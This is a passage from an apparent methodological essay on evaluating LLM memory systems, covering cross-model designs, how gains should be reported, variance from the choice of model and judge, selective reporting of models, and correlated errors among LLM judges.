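| Reader | Contract Memory Compiler | Keyword search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY4-preview | 78.25% | 20.75% | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.50% | 20.50% | 56.0 |
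| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.00% | 11.50% | 43.5 |

Because only the reader changed, these gains show that the selected records help three different models. To find out why, Song and colleagues examined the 233 questions where, with HY4-preview, their method was right and keyword search was wrong. On 218 of them, the search had missed at least one record that the method had selected. A better reader can't easily make up for missing evidence. On questions that need only one fact, the two methods scored within 1.3 points of each other with every reader.

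The Llama result also shows that the size of an interaction depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. The method's gain is 14 points smaller with Llama than with HY4-preview, but its score is 4.8 times the baseline's with Llama and 3.8 times with HY4-preview. A paper that reports gains in points should also report the underlying scores, so that readers can calculate the ratios.

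A separate test replaced the language model that extracted the facts with hand-written grammar rules. With HY4-preview as the reader, accuracy went from 78.25% to 79.75%, so the method's score is stable under a very different extractor. Whether its gain over keyword search is equally stable is unknown, because the published comparisons don't include keyword search's score with the facts from the grammar rules.

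An evaluator needs a crossed design, which tests every writer with every reader, to separate the effects of the writer, the reader and their pairing. The design also needs to include the baselines so that the evaluator can calculate gains. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* crosses three writers with four readers, but only for its own memory system, so it reports scores and no gains. Adding a baseline can take relatively few extra runs. With three writers and three readers, the method needs nine sets of answers, but a baseline that searches the raw conversation needs only three because it has no writer.

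### What a pattern of gains suggests

Once the gains are in a table, their pattern can point to a particular artefact. Here are invented results for three methods that look equally good in the original set-up, where one model writes the notes and answers from them:

| Invented gain (points) | Original set-up | Equally strong reader from another company | Stronger reader from another company | Different answer extractor |
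|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Method Q | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Method R | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Method P helps only when the writer and reader match, so its gain may come only from the reader's familiarity with the style. A test with only the stronger reader would not have distinguished P from Q, so the equally strong reader is useful.

P's results may also have arisen because the model left facts it already knew out of its notes, or because the researchers adjusted the prompts until they worked well with that one model. To test for style, an evaluator can have a third model reword the notes without seeing the original conversation. If the gain then appears with other readers, style is the likely cause, because the third model had no source for any missing facts.

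Method Q may be compensating for a weakness in the response model. For example, a method that works out dates in advance will help a model that is bad at dates but do little for one that handles them well. The gain is an artefact only if a paper presents it as a general improvement in memory.

A gain can also shrink because the baseline already makes few errors. A method that corrects half of the baseline's errors adds 20 points when the baseline scores 60%, but only 4 when it scores 92%. If Q still halves the errors with the stronger reader, it still works, and a test with harder questions would show a larger gain.

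The prompts are another possible cause. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MemMachine*, found that GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5 by 2.6% on LongMemEval-S with optimised prompts. If researchers choose their prompts with a small model, a larger model may do worse with the method for reasons unrelated to memory. An evaluator could test this by giving the method and the baseline the same amount of prompt tuning for each reader model. This departs from the rule of changing only one thing, so the evaluator should also publish the results with the original prompts.

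**Method R** loses its whole gain when a different extractor processes the same replies. The gain probably came from the format of the answers, as it did for the models that had learned to put their answers in a box. Alternatively, the new extractor might be missing correct answers from the method. Reading the replies for which the two extractors produce different answers should show which explanation is right.

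If the extractor supplies the facts in a memory, hallucinated content is another possible source of the gain. An invented fact usually lowers the score, but it can raise it if the extractor adds something it learned in training and the question happens to be about it. The gain then disappears with an extractor that records only what the user said. It can also disappear because the new extractor is worse and omits facts the method needs.

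*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) shows that the effect of a better extractor is hard to predict. The researchers kept a Llama model as the answering model and replaced the small Llama model that wrote the memories with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a system that stores summaries, the score on arithmetic tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.88, so the weaker extractor had caused most of its earlier failure. For a system that extracts separate facts, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.12. Sonnet extracted more facts, including more false ones, and the number of invented figures per memory rose from 25.6 to 32.4. On logic tasks, however, both systems improved.

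*EvalMem* (2026) records whether a false fact was already in the memory or whether the response model added it while answering, and repeats this check with several underlying models. If the false fact was already in the memory, replacing the response model will probably not remove the error.

### What to put in the table

A cross-model table should name the exact version of the model in every role. *MemShift* (2026) lists its writers, readers and embedding models, including the replacements, and its run records give the exact revisions. It also notes differences in how the models ran. The researchers removed gpt-oss's reasoning before reading its answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to answer in a fixed data format. These details matter because changing the model often slightly changes the format too.

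Companies also withdraw models. *MEME* repeated one of its experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 because Sonnet 4 was no longer available. One system's score on questions whose correct answer is "uncertain" fell from 0.60 to an average of 0.43. The drop could be due to the new answering model or to variation between runs.

Every baseline should have a score under every response model, but if one is missing, an empty cell is better than a score from a different model. MemFit's LoCoMo table, for instance, has seven methods under GPT-4.1-mini but only four under Gemma 3 27B. Readers can see that MemFit beat the three baselines tested with Gemma and that the other three have no Gemma scores.

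The table should give the worst gain as well as the mean. Gains of 12, 9 and −3 points average 6, but anyone using the third model would be better off with the baseline. The mean also depends on which models the researchers choose. Adding a fourth model on which the method works well would raise it to 7 or 8 without helping users of the third. The worst gain is also imperfect, because it can only stay the same or fall as the researchers add models, and some of that fall will be due to chance.

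The table should also show changes of rank, with the size of the score differences under each model. "Embedding search fell from second to third" sounds more serious than "a lead of 0.05 became a deficit of 0.01". A rank correlation is a useful summary when there are many systems, but it doesn't show which ones moved. *SubtleMemory* (2026) tests six memory systems with four answering models. The correlations between the models' rankings range from 0.899 to 1.000, and the same three systems lead with every model, so a reader can be fairly confident about which systems lead but less confident about their order.

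A paper should report scores for each type of question, at least in an appendix. Without them, nobody could have seen that most of the change in MD-flat's lead came from exact recall.

### The cost of extra models

Six methods with four response models make 24 sets of results, and many research groups can't afford to run a whole pipeline 24 times. But building the memory is often the expensive part, and researchers who freeze the notes have to do it only once for each method.

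Judging by the costs published for *MEME*, adding a second response model costs much less than a second full run. For all 100 episodes, building Graphiti's memory with GPT-4.1-mini cost about $55, while searching it and answering with Sonnet 4 cost about $2. For Mem0, building the memory cost about $10, and searching and answering cost about $4.

The saving is smaller for methods that pass a lot of text to the response model. The baseline that needs no memory, giving Sonnet 4.6 the whole conversation, cost $1.50 per episode and would be the most expensive part of the comparison. A system like Karpathy Wiki, which searches and answers in one loop, leaves no saved text for a new model to answer from.

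Testing the extra models on fewer questions can save money. *SubtleMemory* compared four answering models on 315 questions from two simulated people's histories. *MINDSET* (2026) tested all six of its methods with two answering models on 700 questions from LoCoMo. A subset like this can be enough to detect a large interaction, but it gives little evidence about a narrow lead. With GLM-4.7, MINDSET's F1 was 0.408 and LightMem's was 0.401, a difference that a few questions could reverse.

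Another option is to rerun only some of the baselines, such as the strongest one with the first response model. Since that baseline may not be the strongest with the next model, a simple search through the raw conversation is also worth including. The search takes little compute and doesn't use model-written notes, which could give it an advantage with a particular response model.

Researchers can also leave out the most expensive combinations if they say so. When *MEME* repeated its tests of the model inside each memory system, it omitted two combinations with Claude Opus 4.7 that would have cost an estimated $122 and $743. Both had scored close to zero on the tasks of interest in the first run. Leaving them out is reasonable for a claim about those tasks, but the stability of the two systems' other scores remains unknown.

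The design that takes the least work reuses published baseline scores after checking one of them. In *EnSIMem*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the released code for Memora, a competing memory system, and got 86.23%, compared with the published 86.3%. They took this as support for using the other published scores too. The check is good evidence that their set-up matches the published one for Memora, but weaker evidence for the baselines they did not run. It also covers only the response model used for the published scores, GPT-4.1-mini. To learn whether EnSIMem's lead holds with another response model, someone would still have to run the baselines with that model.

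## How many models are needed, and what the error bars cover

Error bars in benchmark papers usually reflect the number of questions or the variation between repeated runs. Neither shows how much the result depends on the choice of models. If a method's gain differs between response models, that variation adds uncertainty that asking more questions does not reduce.

### Why more questions don't help

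Suppose a researcher tests a memory method with one response model and wants to estimate the method's average gain over many such models. In this invented example, the gain has a variance of 0.09 between questions and 0.0009 between models. The standard deviation between models is 0.03, so a model's gain typically differs from the average by about 3 percentage points.

usual standard error = √(item variance ÷ number of items)

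full standard error = √(item variance ÷ number of items + model variance ÷ number of models)

| Invented design | Usual standard error | Full standard error | 95% interval from the full error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one model | 0.0095 | 0.0315 | ±6.2 points |
| 10,000 items, one model | 0.0030 | 0.0301 | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 items, three models | 0.0095 | 0.0197 | ±3.9 points |

In the first design, the model variance contributes more to the full standard error than the item variance does, even though the item variance is 100 times larger, because the design divides the item variance by 1,000 and the model variance by 1. Using ten times as many questions cuts the usual standard error by two thirds but the full standard error by only 4%. Adding two models instead cuts the full standard error by 37% and requires 3,000 answers per method rather than 10,000. The formula is a simplification,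 since it takes the variances as known and ignores that some questions suit one model better than another.

A larger test can make the usual confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing shows this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Three judge models scored each match with five prompts, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. With 100 matches, 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained that value roughly as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around one judge's average.

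### Total Evaluation Error

Messing's remedy is a framework called **Total Evaluation Error**, which estimates how much each part of a pipeline adds to the uncertainty. It starts from the equation for scores that the first section described in words:

Y = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + τₕ + λₘ + pair terms + ε + ρ

Y is one score, μ is the overall mean, and the next four terms are the effects of item i, prompt wording v, temperature h and model m. The term ε covers any remaining effect specific to a combination of these, and ρ is the variation between identical runs.

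Statisticians call this a mixed model because it treats some factors as random and others as fixed. Items and prompt wordings are random, meaning they represent a larger set the evaluator could have drawn from. Temperature and the language model are fixed because evaluators normally choose them on purpose.

The evaluator first runs a small pilot that crosses the factors likely to matter, such as a few judges with a few prompts, and estimates the variance of each term. The next step is to project those variances onto designs that nobody has run yet. For N items, V prompts, M models and R repeats, the main parts of the projection are

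variance of the average = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(model)/M + σ²(item, model)/(N × M) + σ²(prompt, model)/(V × M) + … + σ²(repeat)/(N × V × M × R)

Each variance term shrinks only as the numbers in its denominator grow. The model term is not divided by N, so increasing N does not reduce it. This is the problem in the invented example.

Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three judges decided whether 141 replies from four chatbots were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements between judges over particular replies added 16.7%, and particular combinations of judge and prompt wording added another 12.4%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

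Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, would lower it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the original. An evaluator with no extra money could lower the standard error by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

The 49% reduction in standard error is more than extra judges could achieve alone, since tripling their number lowers it by at most 42%. The prompts seem to account for the rest. If the published shares describe the full design, reversing its averaging over judges and prompts suggests that interactions between judge and prompt account for about half the variance when there is one of each. The same calculation reproduces the 49%. A prompt can therefore have a large effect on individual judges' scores even though its average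 effect is close to zero.

The best use of a budget differs between benchmarks. On MMLU, where a program rather than a judge checks answers against a key, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. According to the projection, it is best there to add questions first, and to add prompts only when the questions run out. Using the same budget to repeat each question three times made errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

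A pilot can only measure variation among the judges and prompts it includes. The equation also has no term for a judge paired with a model under test, so it would not isolate self-preference.

### A ceiling on reliability

Total Evaluation Error builds on **generalizability theory**, which researchers in educational testing developed to deal with exams that several people mark. It separates real differences between pupils from differences due to the markers and the questions, then projects how many of each an exam needs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* applies it to benchmarks with an AI judge, with the system under test in the place of the pupil:

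reliability = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + error variance)

Part of the error variance arises because different judges favour different systems. With a single judge, adding questions does not reduce this part, so reliability has a ceiling. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, one judge with 77 questions and two judges with 30 both gave a reliability of 0.75. One judge could not have reached 0.80 with any number of questions.

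The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable and on the task they are given. With one scoring scheme, MT-Bench's ceiling was 0.798 for six current judges and 0.600 for a panel of nine that included an old model and a deliberately weak one. When judges chose between two replies instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986, but the reply shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

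The same reasoning applies to a method's gain, with response models in place of judges. The method-by-model interaction, c(m, r) in the previous section, limits how precisely the gain can be estimated.

Model choice isn't always the main source of error. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest was common to the models, so adding more models to the panel could do little to reduce it.

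### Named models and new ones

A claim that a method helps with the models in the table treats those models as fixed, so its error bar needs to cover only the variation across questions and repeated runs. Claiming that the method would help with an untested model means treating the tested models as a random sample, so the error bar must also cover the variation between them.

*MemoryTax* (2026) shows that a correct result for one model can be a poor prediction for newer models. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system Mem0 scored 78%, against 74% for giving the model the whole conversation. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 scored 80% and the whole conversation 92%. With Claude Opus 5.5, both scored 95%. The model that builds Mem0's memory also changed, so the response model may not be the only cause of the difference.

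Analyses usually treat models as fixed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), for example, recommends a fixed effect for the model and a random effect for the question. This suits a ranking because its readers want to know about the specific models listed.

Messing's approach lies between the two. The equation treats judges as fixed, but the intervals include the spread among them, which makes them wider than necessary for a claim about those particular judges. The intervals may still be too narrow for a claim about new judges, because they use the standard multiplier of 1.96, which is too small when the spread is estimated from only three judges.

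*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) ran its analysis twice, treating its six models first as a fixed set and then as a random sample. The effects on its measure of hallucination remained statistically significant in the second analysis, but according to the paper, six models give a very imprecise estimate of the variation between models.

That second version let each model have its own general level but assumed that the effects were the same size in all of them. In the terms of the previous section, it made the model effect b(r) random and left out the interaction c(m, r). An analysis like this can't show that a method's gain extends to new models, because it assumes the gain is the same across models instead of testing whether it is. To test that, the equation has to let the gain vary between models.

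### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for questions in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). **Benchmark accuracy** is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while **generalized accuracy** is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it.

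NIST's announcement, *New Report*, says that evaluators should state whether they are measuring benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The choice of measure can change a conclusion, because two language models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has the wider interval.

Keller and colleagues suggest a generalized linear mixed model, which jointly estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. In a test on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

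NIST's analysis also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its example, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether an argument is logically valid. Models answered the same question more consistently in the table task, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more for the table task, while repeating runs would improve it more for the logic task.

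"Generalized" here means new questions, not new models. Researchers could follow NIST's advice exactly, publish a sound interval for generalized accuracy, and still have no evidence about a response model they did not test. But the advice to name the target applies equally well to models.

### What two gains can support

In *MEME*, the file-based memory MD-flat beat embedding search by 0.09 when GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions and by 0.22 when Claude Sonnet 4 did. The evidence for these two models is fairly good, because *MEME* has roughly 100 or more questions of each kind, which puts the 95% interval for each gain at about ±0.04. This rough calculation treats the questions as independent and the two systems' errors as unrelated.

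The two gains are the only data points for estimating the mean gain for new models. Their mean is 0.155 and their standard deviation is 0.092, so the standard error of the mean is 0.092 ÷ √2, or 0.065. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, because two values give hardly any information about how much gains vary. The interval is 0.155 ± 0.83, or −0.67 to 0.98. A gain on this benchmark must be between −1 and 1, so the interval is too wide to be useful.

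The next table shows what would happen if further models had the same average gain and the same spread.

| Response models | Multiplier | 95% interval for the average gain over new models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | −0.67 to 0.98 |
| 3 | 4.30 | −0.07 to 0.38 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.09 to 0.22 |

Adding a third model narrows the interval far more than adding any later one. With five models, the interval excludes zero, but it is an interval for the average across models. The interval for a single new model would run from −0.12 to 0.43, so someone who adopted MD-flat with a sixth model might still do worse than with embedding search.

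The number of models needed depends mostly on how much their gains differ. With five response models, the MemFit memory system beat plain search by 2.8 to 4.5 points of F1. The average gain is 3.4 points, with an interval of ±0.8, which is narrow enough to be useful. If the gains had ranged from −5 to 12 points, ten models might not have been enough to tell whether MemFit was better than plain search.

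*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers who test fewer than five independent models to treat the results as descriptive and not generalise beyond those models. Five is a sensible minimum, and MemFit has exactly five models, but two are Gemma models and two are OpenAI's, so arguably fewer than five are independent.

All these intervals also assume that the tested models are a random sample, but researchers choose models that are popular, affordable and available at the time. Even a random sample of today's models would be little help in predicting results for next year's if stronger models need the method less, as the *MemoryTax* results suggest.

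### Counting the gains that are positive

A sign test needs less information because it uses only the sign of each gain. It gives the probability of getting at least as many positive gains as were observed if the method were equally likely to help or hurt. If all k gains are positive, this probability is (1/2)ᵏ.

| Response models, all with a positive gain | Probability by chance | Probability that all agree in either direction |
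|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

If a method improves the score on all three models tested, that is mild evidence that it helps. Gains on all five of five models meet the conventional 5% threshold, but only if the researchers predicted beforehand that the method would help. If one of the five models doesn't improve, the result misses the threshold, because at least four gains out of five happen by chance 19% of the time.

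The sign test is most useful when the gains are uneven. Suppose five models gain 1, 1, 2, 3 and 20 points. The average is 5.4, but the 20-point gain widens the interval to about −5 to 16, which includes zero. The sign test still gives 3.1%. This supports the claim that the method usually helps, but doesn't show whether to expect a gain of 1 point or 20.

These probabilities assume that the models are independent. If two of the five are versions of the same model and always agree, there are only four independent results, and the probability rises from 3.1% to 6.3%. The models also usually answer the same questions, so if those questions happen to suit the method, several gains can turn positive together even if the models are unrelated. A large set of questions reduces that risk.

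### Choosing the models after seeing the results

These calculations fail if the researchers tried other models and left them out. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much freedom such choices give researchers. They had 18 models, with several prompts each, label texts that people had already labelled for 37 tasks from published social science. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from the human labels.

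For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases and failed to show a real one in 68.1%.

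Even for honest researchers, a single combination led to the wrong conclusion on average about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These studies used models to label data, so the percentages don't carry over to memory methods, but selecting a combination works the same way in both.

Suppose a method has an average gain of zero, and its gains vary between models with the standard deviation of 3 points used earlier. If a researcher tries ten response models and publishes only the best three, their average gain will be about 3.2 points. The selection also invalidates the sign test. If the researcher had tried only three models, all three gains would be positive 12.5% of the time, but with ten models, at least three will be positive about 95% of the time.

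This kind of selection has already affected a leaderboard. Messing cites evidence that 27 private versions of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before its launch, and that only the best score was published. If one judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would raise a rating by 56 points on average. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the increase to 32 points.

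Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report results for every combination. A researcher with a fixed list of three models can't replace a model that shows a loss, so the 12.5% is valid again. Readers can also check whether the paper leaves out a model on the list.

Registration doesn't prevent a biased list, because a team that knows from earlier work which models suit its method can register those. A selection rule, such as taking the newest mid-priced model from each of five developers on a stated date, makes this harder. The plan also needs a rule for replacing a model that its developer withdraws. It should fix the baselines, the prompts and the main measure too, because otherwise the researchers could keep every model on the list and still choose whichever measure gave the largest gain.

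## Errors that all the models share

Registering a list of models in advance doesn't help if every model on the list has the same fault. If a benchmark rewards something that all current models do, a method can raise scores with every model even though the gain is an artefact. Testing a sixth or seventh model would only reproduce the same artefact.

### Imagined documents that may be remembered

Search programs often miss a relevant document because it uses different words from the query. HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings, has a language model write a hypothetical document that answers the query. It converts both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for real documents whose embeddings are close to the average of the two. Query2doc adds a hypothetical document to several copies of the query and runs an ordinary keyword search. The hypothetical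 document may contain mistakes, but it should resemble the relevant real documents.

In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on three fact-checking benchmarks, with seven models writing the documents. In one benchmark, FEVER, the search has to find the Wikipedia sentences that support or refute a claim. Annotators had already marked these sentences, known as the gold evidence, and recall is the share of them that appears in the first five results.

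HyDE raised recall on FEVER from 26.8% to between 35.0% and 40.4%, depending on the model. Query2doc raised it from 31.0% to between 35.1% and 38.3%. On average, both methods also beat their baselines on the other two benchmarks. Seven gains out of seven would easily be significant in a sign test.

The researchers then examined whether the models had imagined the documents or remembered them. For a claim about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's illness, one document gave the years of two of her cancer diagnoses, 1999 and 2009, and both are in the gold evidence. A claim counted as matched if at least one sentence in the document followed from the gold evidence, according to GPT-4o-mini. These are the results when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the documents:

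| Recall (%) | No expansion, all claims | Expansion, matched claims | Expansion, unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 68.4 | 50.8 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 63.3 | 45.9 |

Recall is above the baseline for matched claims and below it for unmatched ones. This suggests that the methods work because the models memorized the evidence in training, since a sentence is much easier to find when the query contains a close copy of it. Language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia, so switching to a different model would not remove the advantage.

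But matched claims may be easier. A model is more likely to know about a famous person, and plain search may also find the evidence on that person more easily. Plain search's 26.8% recall is an average over all claims, and Yoon and colleagues don't report it separately for matched and unmatched ones. With HyDE, 83.5% of FEVER claims were matched. If plain search had a recall of 29.1% on those and 15% on the rest, its average would still be 26.8%, but HyDE would have gained 10.9 points on matched claims and 8.4 on unmatched ones. Remembering the evidence would then have made little difference to the gain.

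Unmatched claims make up 16.5% of the total, so even if plain search had found nothing for them, they could account for at most 3.9 points of HyDE's 10.5-point gain. At least 6.6 points come from matched claims, although this doesn't prove that the remembered sentences caused the gain.

GPT-4o-mini is also the most extreme case. With four of the seven models, HyDE's recall on unmatched FEVER claims stayed above 26.8%. Another weakness is that the matching rule can count a sentence that only rewords a true claim as a match, because a true claim follows from its own evidence. The researchers removed near-exact copies of the claim but not looser paraphrases.

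*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison for other search tasks. The study separated questions that Llama 3 8B could answer by itself from those it could not, and measured plain search on each group. The score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

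| Keyword search (NDCG@10) | Plain search, model lacks the answer | Plain search, model knows the answer | Query2doc's gain, model lacks the answer | Query2doc's gain, model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.7 | 19.9 | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| MS MARCO | 27.2 | 20.1 | −1.1 | +4.0 |

On these two datasets, plain search scored lower on the questions the model could answer. Easier questions therefore can't explain the larger gains, though the lower starting scores left more room to improve. On Natural Questions, most of the gain remained even when the model could not answer the question, so memorized answers are only part of the reason Query2doc works there.

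Whether a gain from a model's memory is an artefact again depends on the claim. *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE* (2025) describes the model's knowledge as what HyDE is meant to exploit. A company whose users ask about well-known subjects will benefit from that knowledge. Fact-checkers often need evidence on new or obscure subjects, so a benchmark full of Wikipedia facts would overstate the gain for them.

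### How often models make the same mistakes

Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies.

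Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but shared errors affect a benchmark in the same way whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

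Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, their similarity, adjusted for chance, is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Among 130 models, similarity between models of comparable accuracy from different developers increased with accuracy.

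This similarity also affects judges. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. A judge from another company may therefore still miss the response model's mistakes.

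Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this agreement is surprising. If some questions are easy and others hard, independent models will succeed and fail on the same ones. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models the excess became slightly negative.

But they point out that this correction estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared misconception looks hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost independent, but the excess agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies.

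An outside measure of difficulty avoids this circularity. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the paper used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. People and models may find different items difficult, but this is fairly strong evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

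### How alike models write

Models may also share a style, which matters if readers or judges respond to it. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. The average similarity between different models' answers, measured with embeddings, was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

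*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that two answers to the same request will always have a lot in common. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this overlap doesn't explain all of the convergence. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. Neither study includes comparable answers from people, so it isn't clear how unusual this much similarity is.

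If the models have become even modestly alike, swapping their roles could be less informative, because notes from GPT, Claude and Gemini might all benefit from the same preference for model-written text.

### Why five models can count as two

When models share only some of their errors, statisticians express the overlap as an effective number of independent models:

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

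Here k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The errors of Kohli's judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so five judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and all nine to 2.2. Adding similar judges could not raise the effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to newer judges, which had to pick the better of two responses.

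| Judges | Number of judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models come from three companies, but their errors overlap so much that they count as fewer than one and a half independent judges. Those errors are rare, as the models were right 92% of the time on average. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also reasonably accurate. Small models increase the effective number of judges, but the vote of all 11 judges was right on 91.5% of the pairs, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

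These correlations can't be applied directly to a method's gains, because two response models may make similar errors and still benefit differently from a memory system. Still, given these figures, coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models' errors are independent.

Shared errors also distort significance tests that treat every verdict as a separate observation. If ten judges each mark 100 pairs, such a test counts 1,000 observations, even though the judges' verdicts on the same pair are not independent. Hossain and colleagues compared this test with one that treats each pair as one observation. In up to 28% of their samples, only the test that counted every verdict found a significant difference. Averaging the judges' verdicts on each pair before running the test avoids this problem.

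It does not remove a bias that affects every question in the same direction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a benchmark has a flaw that makes a useless method gain with every model. If there is no flaw, each model is equally likely to show a gain or a loss. The probability of five gains out of five is then

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)⁵ = 22.5%

The sign test, which ignores the flaw, gives 3.1%. With ten models, the true figure is still 20.1%. Lowering it below 20% requires evidence about the flaw itself, however many models are tested.

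### Human labels on a random sample

In Kohli's study, human labels exposed errors that a panel of models would miss. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The published figures imply that all nine chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51.

Many evaluators save money by having people check only the items on which models disagree. Under that rule, no person would check any of those 29 items. If all the judges are wrong on the same 5.1% of items, a random sample of 100 items will contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is only about 0.5%. With a sample of 20, that chance is 35%.

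Human graders should check a method's gain by marking the method's and the baseline's answers to the same random sample of questions. If the model judges' scores show a much larger gain than the human graders' scores, the judges probably share a bias towards the method. A sample of 100 questions is too small to confirm a 2-point gain, but it can reveal a large bias.

Kohli's study used labels from an existing dataset, but 100 labels for each of 1,000 items means 100,000 human decisions. Questions with clear answers need far fewer labels per item. People also disagree, especially on ambiguous sentences, so some of the 51 items may have no clearly correct label.

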